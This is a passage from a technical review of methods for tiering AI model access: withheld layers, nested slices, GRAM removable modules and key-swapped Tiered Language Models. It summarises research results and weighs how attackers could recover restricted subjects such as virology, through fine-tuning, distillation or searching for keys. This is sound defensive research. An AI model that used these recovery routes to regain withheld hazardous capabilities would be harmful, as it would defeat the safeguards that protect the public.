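The last column is the score of a copy that started with no original weights. These copies scored above zero because many of the tests are multiple-choice, and they scored almost nothing on programming and mathematics. Withholding the first layers therefore protected the models just as well as withholding everything, while withholding the last layer protected them poorly. In Llama2-7B, each option withheld a single layer with about 3% of the parameters. When Huang and colleagues used 500,000 examples instead of 51,000, the copy with a new last layer rose to 96.9%, but the one with a new first layer reached only 25.8%.

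A wrong first layer is so harmful because its errors pass through every later layer. Huang and colleagues also prove that in an idealized, infinitely deep network, replacing an early enough layer with random parameters makes the output collapse to rank one, so the network can barely distinguish one token from another. But trained parameters are not random, so the proof doesn't show that longer training would fail, and even 500,000 examples is tiny compared with pretraining. The high scores may also be somewhat inflated, since about half of the original 51,000 examples came from MMLU, one of the benchmarks. On MMLU, the Llama2-7B copy with a new last layer reached 110% of the original model's score.

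Unlike these models, a nested slice works without the missing parameters. It has no broken layer to spread errors through the rest, so the collapse that protected the first layers would not protect a slice. Its holder may also lack the query access to the full model that Huang and colleagues' attack depends on. For slices as for these models, the share of parameters withheld is a poor guide to how hard they are to replace.

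The two approaches also withhold opposite parts of the model. *SLIP* (2024), another scheme for protecting models on other people's machines, uses SVD to split the most critical layers and keeps their key components on a secure computer, so that what remains is of little use. A nested slice has to be useful, so it contains the most important parts, which are also a good basis for further training. In *Weight Subcloning* (Samragh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023), small models that started from the most important weights of larger ones trained about four times faster than models that started from random weights.

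### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

The holder of a slice can also train it on a stronger model's output instead of ordinary text. This method, called distillation, is how NVIDIA built its nested models. It is efficient because a model's full output contains more information than the text it writes. For example, ordinary text completes "the capital of Australia is" with one answer, Canberra. A strong model might give Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 6%, and these numbers also show which mistakes are plausible. Taghibakhshi and colleagues trained on these full probabilities. A customer who only sees a model's text gets less from each answer, but can still ask for worked solutions and explanations on topics of their choice.

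Even with distillation, the smaller Star Elastic models scored below their teacher, so someone who wants the full model's general ability would also have to add parameters to the slice. No study seems to have tested distillation and added parameters together on a nested slice. Combining them might take less training than the estimates above, most of which come from training on ordinary text.

The recipient also needs access to a suitable teacher. If the teacher is an open-weight model as strong as the withheld one, the recipient could use it directly and would have little reason to rebuild the slice. If the teacher is available only through an API, the provider can refuse dangerous questions and watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. If the provider does this well, customers could still use its harmless answers to train general ability, but they would get much less of the subject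 it wants to restrict. Distillation is therefore a greater threat to a tier that protects commercial value than to one that restricts a hazardous subject, unless users can get around the provider's safeguards.

### Regaining one subject

Someone who holds a slice may want to recover only one restricted subject, and a slice cut by size is a good starting point for that. In designs such as *MatFormer*, every size trains on the same kinds of text, so the slice's training included the restricted subject, unlike that of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The slice may still have learned less about the subject than the full model did. Fine-tuning can also devote the slice's limited capacity to that subject, and the holder may not mind if the model gets worse at others, such as history or customer service.

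Nobody has measured how much data it would take to train a nested slice back to the full model's level. Experiments in which a few examples restored an ability don't reliably predict this, because those models were large enough to perform at the original level and had already done so. A slice may never have reached the full model's level in the subject. Examples can quickly bring out what the slice has already learned, but anything that only the outer neurons had learned has to be learned again.

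The cost also depends on whether the recipient wants to teach the model specific facts or improve a broad skill. A few hundred facts would fit into a very small run, if the recipient has them in writing. A broad skill takes much more training. Liew and Kato, who trained finished models further on computer code and mathematics, note that such training typically uses billions of tokens, which puts it near the third row of the table of illustrative runs. A run of that size still costs less than a thousandth as much as pretraining the full model.

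Hard reasoning may be the exception. The Apriel developers also dropped layers from their 12-billion-parameter model to reach 10 and 8 billion parameters. Reasoning models trained at those sizes did not immediately give comparable results, and the developers concluded that size matters a great deal for reasoning. If the restricted task is to plan a long experiment or find a subtle flaw in a program, facts and examples may not be enough, and the recipient may have to enlarge the slice. Size tiers therefore give the most protection for tasks that are difficult in themselves and the least for dangerous knowledge that is easy to state. A developer who wants to protect such knowledge would have to keep it out of the inner parameters during training.

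## Does storing each restricted subject in its own removable module help?

A developer can keep a subject out of the inner parameters by training it into a small module that the rest of the network can run without. Roland and colleagues, at AE Studio and Anthropic, built such a system, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Removing a module weakened their model on that module's subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data would have, and one training run produced every tier. The method shares the weaknesses of data filtering. Subjects that overlap with general knowledge are hard to remove, and someone who has the remaining network can teach it a removed subject again.

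### How GRAM trains a core and its modules

GRAM widens every feed-forward layer of a transformer. The layer's original neurons form the core, which always runs. Each restricted subject gets a much smaller group of extra neurons, its module. The layer adds up the outputs of the parts that are switched on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The core is nested in all of them, and core plus virology is nested in core plus virology plus cybersecurity. But core plus virology and core plus cybersecurity each contain something the other lacks, so these tiers can differ by subject as well as by size.

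The developer labels each training text as general or as belonging to one restricted subject, and the label determines which parameters learn from it. On a batch of general text, called a core batch, the core runs and learns. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core adapts to having modules switched on. On an auxiliary batch, which contains text from one restricted subject such as virology, the core and that subject's module both run. The module always learns from the batch, but the core and the other shared parameters, such as attention, learn from it only with probability p_as.

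The setting p_as therefore controls how much virology the core learns. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes a core that stays frozen during virology text, which would mean a p_as of 0. In the main experiments, though, p_as was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the restricted batches.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure each model by its loss, or prediction error, on text about a subject. Raw losses are hard to compare, because the same improvement takes far more training late in a run than early on. They therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and fit a curve to its loss on each subject,

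L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. A model's compute ratio is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach that model's loss, divided by the number it needed to reach its own final loss.

Suppose A is 30, s₀ is 0, α is 0.25 and the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 30/10,000^0.25 = 3. If a restricted model has a loss of 3.57, the baseline reached that loss after (30/3.57)⁴ ≈ 5,000 steps, so the restricted model's compute ratio is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the restricted model matches the baseline, and a higher ratio means it has a lower loss.

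A ratio of 0.5 is best judged against a model trained without the subject. It does not mean that half the knowledge is gone, because a half-trained model already predicts text nearly as well as a finished one, and a model trained without virology papers still learns grammar and a lot of biology from general text.

The ratio shows how harmful the leakage is. These figures come from 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted subjects.

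| p_as | General stories | Topic, module on | Topic, module off | Module off, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn from everything gives trusted users the best model, but switching off a module then withholds little. The other setting, p_cr, also involves a trade-off. At 0, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on. At 1, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them. At values in between, it scored about 0.93 with or without a module.

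### Earlier versions of the idea

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying technique. In training, each example produces a gradient, which is a set of adjustments to the model's parameters. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that the example changes only chosen parameters. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The deletion raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text, more than the 1.69 on hazardous-biology text, so the model needed a short repair. After the repair and a little retraining on biology, the loss was above its original level by 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on hazardous biology.

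Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by also training the model to work with the restricted parameters set to zero. They removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and briefly tested the versions with and without it as access tiers. With the strictest settings, the complete model was no better at biology than a baseline trained with 15% of the compute, so trusted users would have gained little. With looser settings, the complete model matched a baseline trained with 70% of the compute, and the model left after the deletion matched one trained with 12%.

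### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main GRAM experiment used models of about 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and each of the four restricted subjects had about 40 million tokens. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp, a programming language, from the general code and used it to represent a specialized or private codebase. They put ordinary scientific papers in the general data, in the same format as the restricted ones, so that a module could not score well just by learning what a paper looks like. The core had 6,400 neurons per layer, and each module had 640 per layer, for a total of 49 million parameters per module.

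They compared GRAM with three alternatives:

- Data filtering trained five separate models, one on general text only and four on general text plus one subject.
- Low-rank adapters started from a model trained only on general text. For each subject, they froze that model and trained an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product adds a low-rank change to a weight matrix.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trained a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on restricted text.

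The table gives compute ratios averaged over the same five combinations of subjects. The last column applies the earlier recovery formula, using the baseline's ratio of 1 as the original performance.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after fine-tuning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 | 10% |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 19% |
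| Low-rank adapters | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 | 9% |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 | 83% |

GRAM removed subjects almost as thoroughly as filtering did, with a fifth of the training compute. It did slightly worse on general text but better than filtering on the subjects it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this advantage to learning that carries over from one subject to another, but GRAM also sampled the restricted texts three to four times as often as their share of the data, which probably helped.

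### What half a million tokens restored

To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each removed subject. That is about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the subject's full training data. They allowed up to 200 passes over this sample, at a quarter of the original peak learning rate, and recorded the lowest loss on text outside the sample.

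MaxEnt failed this test, like the unlearning methods in earlier studies. Anthropic describes GRAM as resisting about as well as data filtering, which slightly overstates GRAM's resistance. GRAM regained about twice as large a share of what it had lost as the filtered models did, and the reported error ranges for the two final scores do not overlap. Leakage is probably the reason, since GRAM's core, unlike the filtered models, had learned from some of the restricted text.

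Roland and colleagues' test uses a very small fine-tuning budget. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on almost 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary, and they warn that "partial recovery should be expected even from data-filtered models" if someone has substantially more data or compute.

The paper's own adapters show how much an attacker could recover by fine-tuning. Each adapter starts from a model that has never trained on the restricted subjects, which is what an attacker would have after a developer deleted every module. Training on the full 40 million tokens of virology, mixed with an equal number of batches of general text, brought that model to 0.95 on virology. This took about 80 million tokens, or 0.5% of the original run. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, a public repository, so an attacker could collect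 similar ones.

Shilov and colleagues also used a larger budget. Their model regained the baseline's loss on biology after 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds of the biology text in the Wikipedia dataset. A model trained without biology or its neighboring subjects needed the same amount, and one that had unlearned biology needed 13 million. Recovery therefore took about seven times as many tokens with removable parameters as it did after unlearning, but it was still possible.

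### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the training data in proportion to model size. The models in the table keep virology, and their scores are averages over the other three subjects. The second column compares the 0.5 million tokens of fine-tuning text with the amount of text on each subject in the full training data.

| Parameters | Fine-tuning text, as a share | Removed, GRAM | After fine-tuning, GRAM | After fine-tuning, filtering | After fine-tuning, adapters |
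|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 22% | 0.704 | 1.089 | 1.051 | 1.024 |
| 100 million | 10% | 0.599 | 0.987 | 0.945 | 0.936 |
| 200 million | 5% | 0.567 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.780 |
| 400 million | 2.6% | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| 800 million | 1.3% | 0.494 | 0.613 | 0.579 | 0.566 |
| 2 billion | 0.5% | 0.434 | 0.502 | 0.474 | 0.459 |
| 5 billion | 0.2% | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.437 |

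The smallest models recovered completely, including the filtered one, while the largest barely improved. But the attacker's data shrank from 22% of the subject's text to 0.2% as the models grew, and Roland and colleagues say they expected recovery to fall for this reason. They did not run a test that gave every model the same share of the text, which would show whether model size itself also increases resistance.

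The fall in the third column, from 0.704 to 0.420, does not depend on the fine-tuning budget. Roland and colleagues suggest that small baselines trained on virology or physics papers learn mostly general language, which a restricted model can pick up elsewhere, while large ones also learn the subject itself. However, they note in their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A restriction can therefore look stronger because the baseline has improved, even as the restricted model becomes more useful to an attacker.

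The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs. At 5 billion, GRAM scored an implausible 1.506 on virology, the subject it kept. In the smaller GRAM models, updates from general text diluted what the modules learned, and the developers oversampled the restricted text to compensate. They fixed the dilution for the largest model but kept the oversampling. A check at 200 million parameters suggests the fix hardly affects the scores on removed subjects, so those scores are probably still comparable.

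### Why missing labels favor modules

Labeling trillions of tokens by subject is expensive and error-prone. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed them from half the data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabeled text as general, so the core learned the restricted subjects from it. GRAM instead ran and updated the core and every module together on unlabeled text.

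| Method | General text | Subjects removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.760 |
| Data filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.857 |

The probable explanation is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training corrects errors, and a module that has already learned virology from labeled text leaves few to correct. Suppose that predicting a certain word in a virology paper requires raising its score by 1.0, and the virology module already supplies 0.9. When a similar sentence appears without a label, the core and the modules only have to learn the remaining 0.1 between them. Under filtering, there is no module, so the core has to learn the whole 1.0.

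Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the restricted subject, and left 144 million tokens of the Spanish unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage of Spanish into the remaining parameters fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

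GRAM's advantage over filtering shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 after fine-tuning, so some of the knowledge missing from its predictions was easy to recover. The missing labels were also random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a hazardous method described in an otherwise ordinary chemistry paper. If none of those texts have labels, the module may never learn to handle them. Cloud and colleagues found some evidence that absorption reaches beyond the labeled examples, since routing only 20 tokens raised the loss on the rest of the hazardous-biology text.

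### Subjects that overlap with general knowledge

Compute ratios vary widely between subjects, which can't be seen from the averages. Roland and colleagues report ratios of 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity when only the virology module is on. Their averages imply a ratio of about 0.69 for virology when its module is off, if each subject's score hardly depends on which other module is on.

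Lisp has an unusual syntax, and the general data contained almost none of it. Cybersecurity shares much more with the general code, web pages and computer science papers that the core learns from. Capabilities that depend on the same knowledge are called entangled, and removing the shared knowledge harms the core, whichever module holds it. Filtering has the same problem. In the experiment with children's stories, leaving out stories about bygone eras lowered the score on such stories only from 0.96 to 0.90, presumably because other stories teach most of what they contain.

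A developer can remove more by drawing the boundary more widely, but the model then gets worse at harmless subjects. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out only biology, the model performed as well on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as a baseline with 7% less compute. The equivalent reduction in compute was 38% with their removable parameters, and 67% when they filtered out those three subjects as well as biology. All three figures would matter to a provider that wants to serve doctors and chemists but withhold help with pathogens, and Wikipedia's "biology" label is much broader than the knowledge that makes a pathogen dangerous.

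Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, although they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others. The GRAM experiments do not test whether routing can isolate abilities relevant to misuse, because they measure only how well the models predict text and include no exam questions, programming tasks or laboratory planning. Average loss also mixes specialist terms with ordinary words that any model can predict. In a few example sentences, Roland and colleagues found that removing a module mainly hurt prediction of words such as "viral", "fission" and "misclassify". A model with a moderate compute ratio could therefore have suffered a serious loss of technical knowledge, or retained enough to be dangerous.

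### Adapters as an alternative

Low-rank adapters can also serve as access tiers. The provider trains the base model without the restricted subjects, then adds a virology adapter for virologists and leaves it off for everyone else. In the main experiment, with correct labels, the adapters removed subjects slightly better than GRAM's modules did, better resisted attempts to recover them through fine-tuning, and performed about as well on the subjects kept. They are also easier to introduce, since a provider can train one for a new subject after the base model is finished.

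The difference comes more from the training method than from the shape of the added parameters. In models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues tried GRAM with adapters instead of its usual extra neurons, and adapter-style training with extra neurons. Each training method gave similar results whether it used adapters or extra neurons.

GRAM did better when a user needed several subjects at once.

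| Parts switched on | General text, GRAM | General text, adapters | Virology, GRAM | Virology, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology only | 0.960 | 0.948 | 0.985 | 0.951 |
| All four subjects | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.948 | 0.780 |

Each adapter had learned to change the base model without the others present, and their changes interfered when added together. GRAM's modules interfered much less, but general performance still fell by about six points, so the most trusted users would get a slightly worse general model. Roland and colleagues report results for six of the 16 combinations: none, each subject alone, and all four. A provider could train a separate adapter for each combination it needs, which would be manageable with four subjects but not with twenty.

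The experiment may also have favored adapters, because each was trained on only 40 million tokens in a single pass. An adapter has limited capacity and might fall behind on a subject with billions of tokens. Roland and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the two methods perform similarly in general or only in this setting.

### Switching a module off and deleting it

A provider that keeps the weights can switch modules on and off for each request, as it can with ranks. It can also multiply a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Roland and colleagues found that performance on the module's subject improved steadily as this number increased, while general performance stayed the same. The provider could therefore grant partial access to a subject.

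Anyone who holds the complete weights can switch a module back on, just as they can raise a lowered rank. Deleting the module leaves a slice, and the recovery figures above measure how hard it is to teach a slice the subject again. AE Studio's newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, with the developer deleting the modules before release.

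Deletion is simple in GRAM because no two subjects share a module. It is harder in the design from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), which gives each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own random set of 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000. The design builds on *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which used similar neurons to isolate memorized passages. Switching off one article's set sharply reduced the model's recall of facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles shared. But the sets overlap, so permanently zeroing an article's neurons also removes a few neurons from other articles' sets. Zeroing the sets of 80 articles would remove about 63% of the pool. Separate modules are the better choice for a few broad subjects, while overlapping sets suit a provider that does not release the model's weights and needs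 to control millions of sources.

A developer would also have to decide when to delete a module. The GRAM models had only been pretrained, whereas a public chatbot also goes through instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation. If the developer tuned the complete model on conversations about virology and let the core learn from them, some knowledge of virology could move into the core before the developer deleted the module. Deleting the module first would avoid this, but the developer would then have to tune the restricted and complete versions separately. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

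## Can a secret key protect a higher tier in weights that everyone holds?

If a developer deletes a module before release, trusted users need some other way to get it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) proposes publishing all the weights and giving those users a secret key. Anyone can run the published Tiered Language Model (TLM) as an ordinary model. The key lists pairs of components to swap, and swapping them produces a second model with abilities the first one lacks. The one fine-tuning attack tried so far did not recover the stored facts that the key protects. But the key probably can't stop someone from teaching the public model a withheld skill, and if one user shares the key, anyone can unlock the second model in their own copy.

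### How swapping neurons makes a second model

Both of a TLM's models use all the parameters, so the public model is not a nested sub-network. The key moves about 5% of the parameters. Most swaps exchange a feed-forward neuron in one layer with a neuron in another, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. A few swaps do the same with attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. For the 180-million-parameter TLM, the key lists 878 pairs of neurons and two pairs of heads.

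A tiny network with four swappable neurons shows the effect. Neurons A and B are in the first layer, and C and D are in the second. Each layer passes its input to both of its neurons and adds their outputs to that input. A outputs its input unchanged, B always outputs 1, C always outputs 3, and D doubles its input. If the network's input is 1, the first layer gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the second gives 3 + 3 + 6 = 12.

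| Swap | First layer | Second layer | Output for input 1 | Output for input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | C, D | 12 | 18 |
| A and B | B, A | C, D | 12 | 18 |
| B and D | A, D | C, B | 8 | 12 |
| A and C | C, B | A, D | 20 | 24 |

Swapping A and B changes nothing, because the layer's sum is the same in any order, so TLM keys only swap neurons between layers. The other two swaps produce different functions, although no neuron's weights have changed. Repeating a swap restores the original network, so one key switches the model in both directions, as the model card for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M* notes.

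Such swaps only damage an ordinary model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A developer therefore has to train with the key from the start rather than add it to a finished model.

### Training both arrangements

In the first stage, both arrangements of the weights learn to predict English web text. Let S be the swappable parameters and R the rest, and let L_pub and L_key be the prediction errors without and with the key. The two groups learn from different errors:

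- S follows the slope of L_key.
- R follows ½ (slope of L_pub) + ½ (slope of L_key).

Suppose the public arrangement would work better if a weight rose by 0.2, and the keyed arrangement would work better if it fell by 0.1. If the weight is in R, it rises by 0.05, the average of the two. If it is in S, it falls by 0.1, regardless of the effect on the public arrangement. Because training doesn't adjust S to suit the public arrangement, that arrangement comes to rely on R, and later changes to S disturb it less.

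In the second stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on private data through the keyed arrangement. This training minimizes

L_private + β · KL(P_before ‖ P_after),

where P_before and P_after are the public model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, and β is 0.1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the public model gave two possible next words 90% and 10% and still does, the penalty is zero. If the probabilities have moved to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23, which adds 0.023 to the total.

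The public model never learns Spanish or any other private subject, but it isn't trained to be bad at them either, because the developer measures this penalty only on English text. Fine-tuning experiments usually compare hidden capabilities with missing ones, and a TLM falls between the two. The published parameters contain the private capability, but it may behave like a missing one for someone who runs and trains only the public arrangement.

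El Feghali and colleagues trained their main models by running both arrangements at every step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. When they ran the keyed arrangement at only one step in 20, which adds about 5% to the computation, a 180-million-parameter model learned Spanish almost as well. The public model also needs about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error. If these two increases simply combine, a TLM takes about 11% more computation than an ordinary model.

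In the most compact encoding, the key would take about 6 kilobytes for the 180-million-parameter model and 13 kilobytes for the 650-million-parameter one. A low-rank adapter that learned Spanish about as well as the smaller TLM took 3 megabytes, 560 times the size of that model's key. Applying the key takes one to two milliseconds for models of these sizes.

### What the key unlocked

El Feghali and colleagues could not test dangerous knowledge in models this small, so they used three harmless substitutes.

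| Parameters | Private training data | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 million | 4 billion tokens of Spanish | Error on Spanish fell steadily | Error on Spanish did not improve |
| 650 million | Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers | Win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate fell to about 15% |
| 180 million | 400 invented biographies | Recalled every fact | Recalled no facts |

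The keyed model clearly did better in Spanish than the public model, but its Spanish still wasn't good. Given the Spanish for "the capital of Spain is", the keyed model continued that it is one of the cities in the province of Madrid, while the public model repeated fragments of the prompt.

The win rates are harder to interpret because El Feghali and colleagues don't name the opponent. Each rate is the share of questions on which another language model preferred the TLM's answer to the opponent's. The final figures add up to about 100%, which would be consistent with a direct comparison between the keyed and public models. In that case, the public model's fall to 15% would only mean that the keyed model had improved. The comparison would still show that the key made a large difference, but not how well the keyed model follows instructions by any outside standard.

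The biographies give the clearest measurement. Each invented person has an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and no two people share a profession, hobby or salary. The model is given three of these facts and must produce the fourth exactly.

The method also works with several tiers. El Feghali and colleagues trained a 180-million-parameter model with three keys, each covering a different 5% of the parameters. They then taught it German through the first key, Turkish through the first two, and Spanish through all three, adding a penalty at each stage to protect the languages learned earlier. Each tier learned its language and kept the earlier ones, while the public model's error on English varied by less than 0.005. For comparison, the keyed 650-million-parameter model's error on English after pretraining was 0.34 lower than that of the 180-million-parameter model.

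These tiers are cumulative, so a user can't get Spanish without also getting German and Turkish. By contrast, the removable modules of Roland and colleagues allow any combination. A TLM developer also has to decide before pretraining how many keys to include, although some could stay unused until a new tier needs them.

### Extracting stored facts

Someone who knows part of the private data might train the public model on that part to recover the rest. Training on a few examples was often enough to unlock password-locked models. To test whether this works on a TLM, El Feghali and colleagues trained all of the public model's parameters on 200 of the 400 biographies, without the key, and then asked about the other 200 people. They did this from three starting points: an ordinary model, a TLM that had not yet seen any biographies, and a TLM that could recall all 400 with its key.

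All three models learned the first 200 biographies within a few passes through the data. None recalled any facts about the other 200, even after 100 passes. The TLM that had stored those facts did no better than the two models that had never seen them.

This is good evidence that the facts did not leak. The key gave perfect recall, so the facts were in the weights, and the other two models provide a control that many recovery tests lack. Deeb and Roger used the same kind of test on unlearned models and recovered most of the facts, so the test can detect hidden knowledge. They also recovered facts from a model whose developers had tried to make it resist fine-tuning, but for that model they searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths. El Feghali and colleagues do not describe a similar search, so a better-tuned attack might still recover some of the biographical facts.

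### Relearning a skill

The biography test can't show whether an attacker could train the public model to do what the keyed model does. One invented person's salary can't be predicted from another's, so a model that wasn't trained on a person's biography should score close to zero on it, however well it learns from the others. But the grammar and vocabulary in one Spanish text do help a model predict the next. An attacker who wants Spanish can therefore train the public model on other Spanish texts, without extracting what is stored under the key.

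El Feghali and colleagues did not train the public arrangement on Spanish or on instructions, either in their main experiments or in their appendices. The nearest evidence is a comparison with an ordinary 180-million-parameter model, which they trained on the same 2 billion tokens of Spanish as the TLM, adjusting the same small share of its parameters without swapping any. It ended with about the same error on Spanish as the TLM with its key.

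They offer this as evidence that the TLM design doesn't limit what the keyed model can learn. It is a bad sign for security, because it means a model of this size can reach the keyed model's level in Spanish without a key. The attacker would start from the TLM's public arrangement instead of an ordinary model, but that probably makes little difference. In the biography test, the public arrangement learned new material about as fast as the ordinary model, and an attacker can train all the parameters, not just 5%.

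This would take modest amounts of data and compute. The Spanish text came from a public dataset, and 2 billion tokens is a ninth of the number used to pretrain the 180-million-parameter model. The TLM's own Spanish training took about two and a half hours on eight data-center GPUs, and the larger model's training on 4 billion tokens took about ten hours. Training on instructions would take even less time. The keyed model passed an 85% win rate within 500 of its 4,773 training steps, or about ten minutes at the run's average speed.

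A direct test would be to train the public arrangement on increasing amounts of Spanish, once before the private stage and once after it. If the model needed less Spanish text after the private stage, some of the hidden ability would have leaked into the public arrangement. If it needed the same amount, the key would have hidden the ability well, but an attacker could still teach the model Spanish with the usual amount of text. Researchers could run this test on a small scale now, because McGill-NLP has published a 67-million-parameter TLM and its key.

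At best, a key makes the public model as hard to teach as one that never learned the subject. This could strongly protect facts that exist only in the developer's records, such as unpublished measurements or a customer's files, but it would be much weaker protection for a widely published field such as virology.

### Finding the key without being told

An attacker could also try to work out the key from the published weights. If a network has N swappable units and the key makes k swaps, the number of possible keys is

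N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2ᵏ · k!).

With four neurons and one swap, this gives 24/(2 × 2 × 1) = 6, including the two useless swaps within a layer. For the 180-million-parameter TLM, the number of possible keys has more than 14,000 digits, so nobody could try them all.

Even with that many possible keys, the lock is weak if an attacker can find the correct key piece by piece. To test this, El Feghali and colleagues applied random subsets of the correct key's swaps and measured how many biography facts the model recalled, averaging over 100 random subsets of each size. Recall stayed near zero until they applied more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply. They compare the key to a cryptographic secret because knowing 85% of it is almost as useless as knowing 5%.

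However, recall of exact facts could stay at zero while something else in the model improved. The keyed arrangement also predicts English well, so an attacker could judge a guessed key by how well the model predicts English text with it. They might also apply a partly correct key and repair the remaining damage with fine-tuning. The partial-key test covers neither approach, and El Feghali and colleagues say they have not tried attacks that use a structured search for the key.

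Such a search would also have fewer possibilities to cover than there are keys, because different keys can produce the same network. In the four-neuron network, swapping A with C and B with D puts C and D in the first layer, and so does swapping A with D and B with C. An attacker on a TLM likewise needs to know only which layer each swapped neuron belongs in, not which neuron it changes places with. The 180-million-parameter model has 12 layers and 1,756 swapped neurons, so there are about 19,000 ways to move a single neuron to a different layer. An attacker could test these one at a time if each correct move had a visible effect. It may not, because the public arrangement already predicts English well, and moving one neuron toward the keyed arrangement could make its predictions worse until most of the others had moved too.

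An attacker can also identify some of the swapped neurons from the weights, because these neurons tend to have smaller weights than their neighbors after private training. An attack that picked the neurons with the smallest weights was right about 54% of the time in the biography model and 52% in the Spanish one, though it was given the number of neurons to pick. It was less accurate on the three-tier model, and it didn't reveal where any neuron belonged.

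If a developer published the model from both before and after the private stage, the two files could reveal every swapped neuron. The private stage changes only the swappable parameters, so anyone could compare the files and see which parameters had changed. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep the earlier version secret.

### Why the lack of a proof matters

El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof of security. The closest theoretical result is in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020), which uses a secret rearrangement of weights to hide one image classifier inside another. The paper proves that deciding whether a network can be rearranged to do well on a second task is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. But encryption needs keys that are hard to find in nearly every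 case, and this proof concerns only the hardest cases. A particular trained network could be much easier.

Schemes without a proof have a poor record in a related field, the protection of private models that run on customers' devices. Some companies disguise the weights of these models by reordering them, rescaling them or adding structured noise. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) defeated several published schemes of this kind. They compared the disguised weights with the public model from which the owner had started, undid much of the disguise, and repaired the rest by fine-tuning on a little data. The result performed about as well as the protected model. A TLM trained from scratch has no public starting model to compare, so this attack doesn't apply directly. But it shows that an attacker can combine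 partial knowledge of the weights with fine-tuning, and no one has published a test of this on a TLM.

A developer who wants stronger security could train an ordinary adapter, encrypt it with a standard cipher and publish it next to the model. The key would be a few dozen bytes long, shorter than any TLM key, and the adapter's security would not depend on how the network had trained. El Feghali and colleagues object to separate adapters because they complicate serving many users, and because withheld weights prevent outside research. Encrypting the adapter solves neither problem, but outside researchers can't run a TLM's private arrangement without the key either, so the TLM's advantage in openness is limited.

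### What happens when one user shares the key

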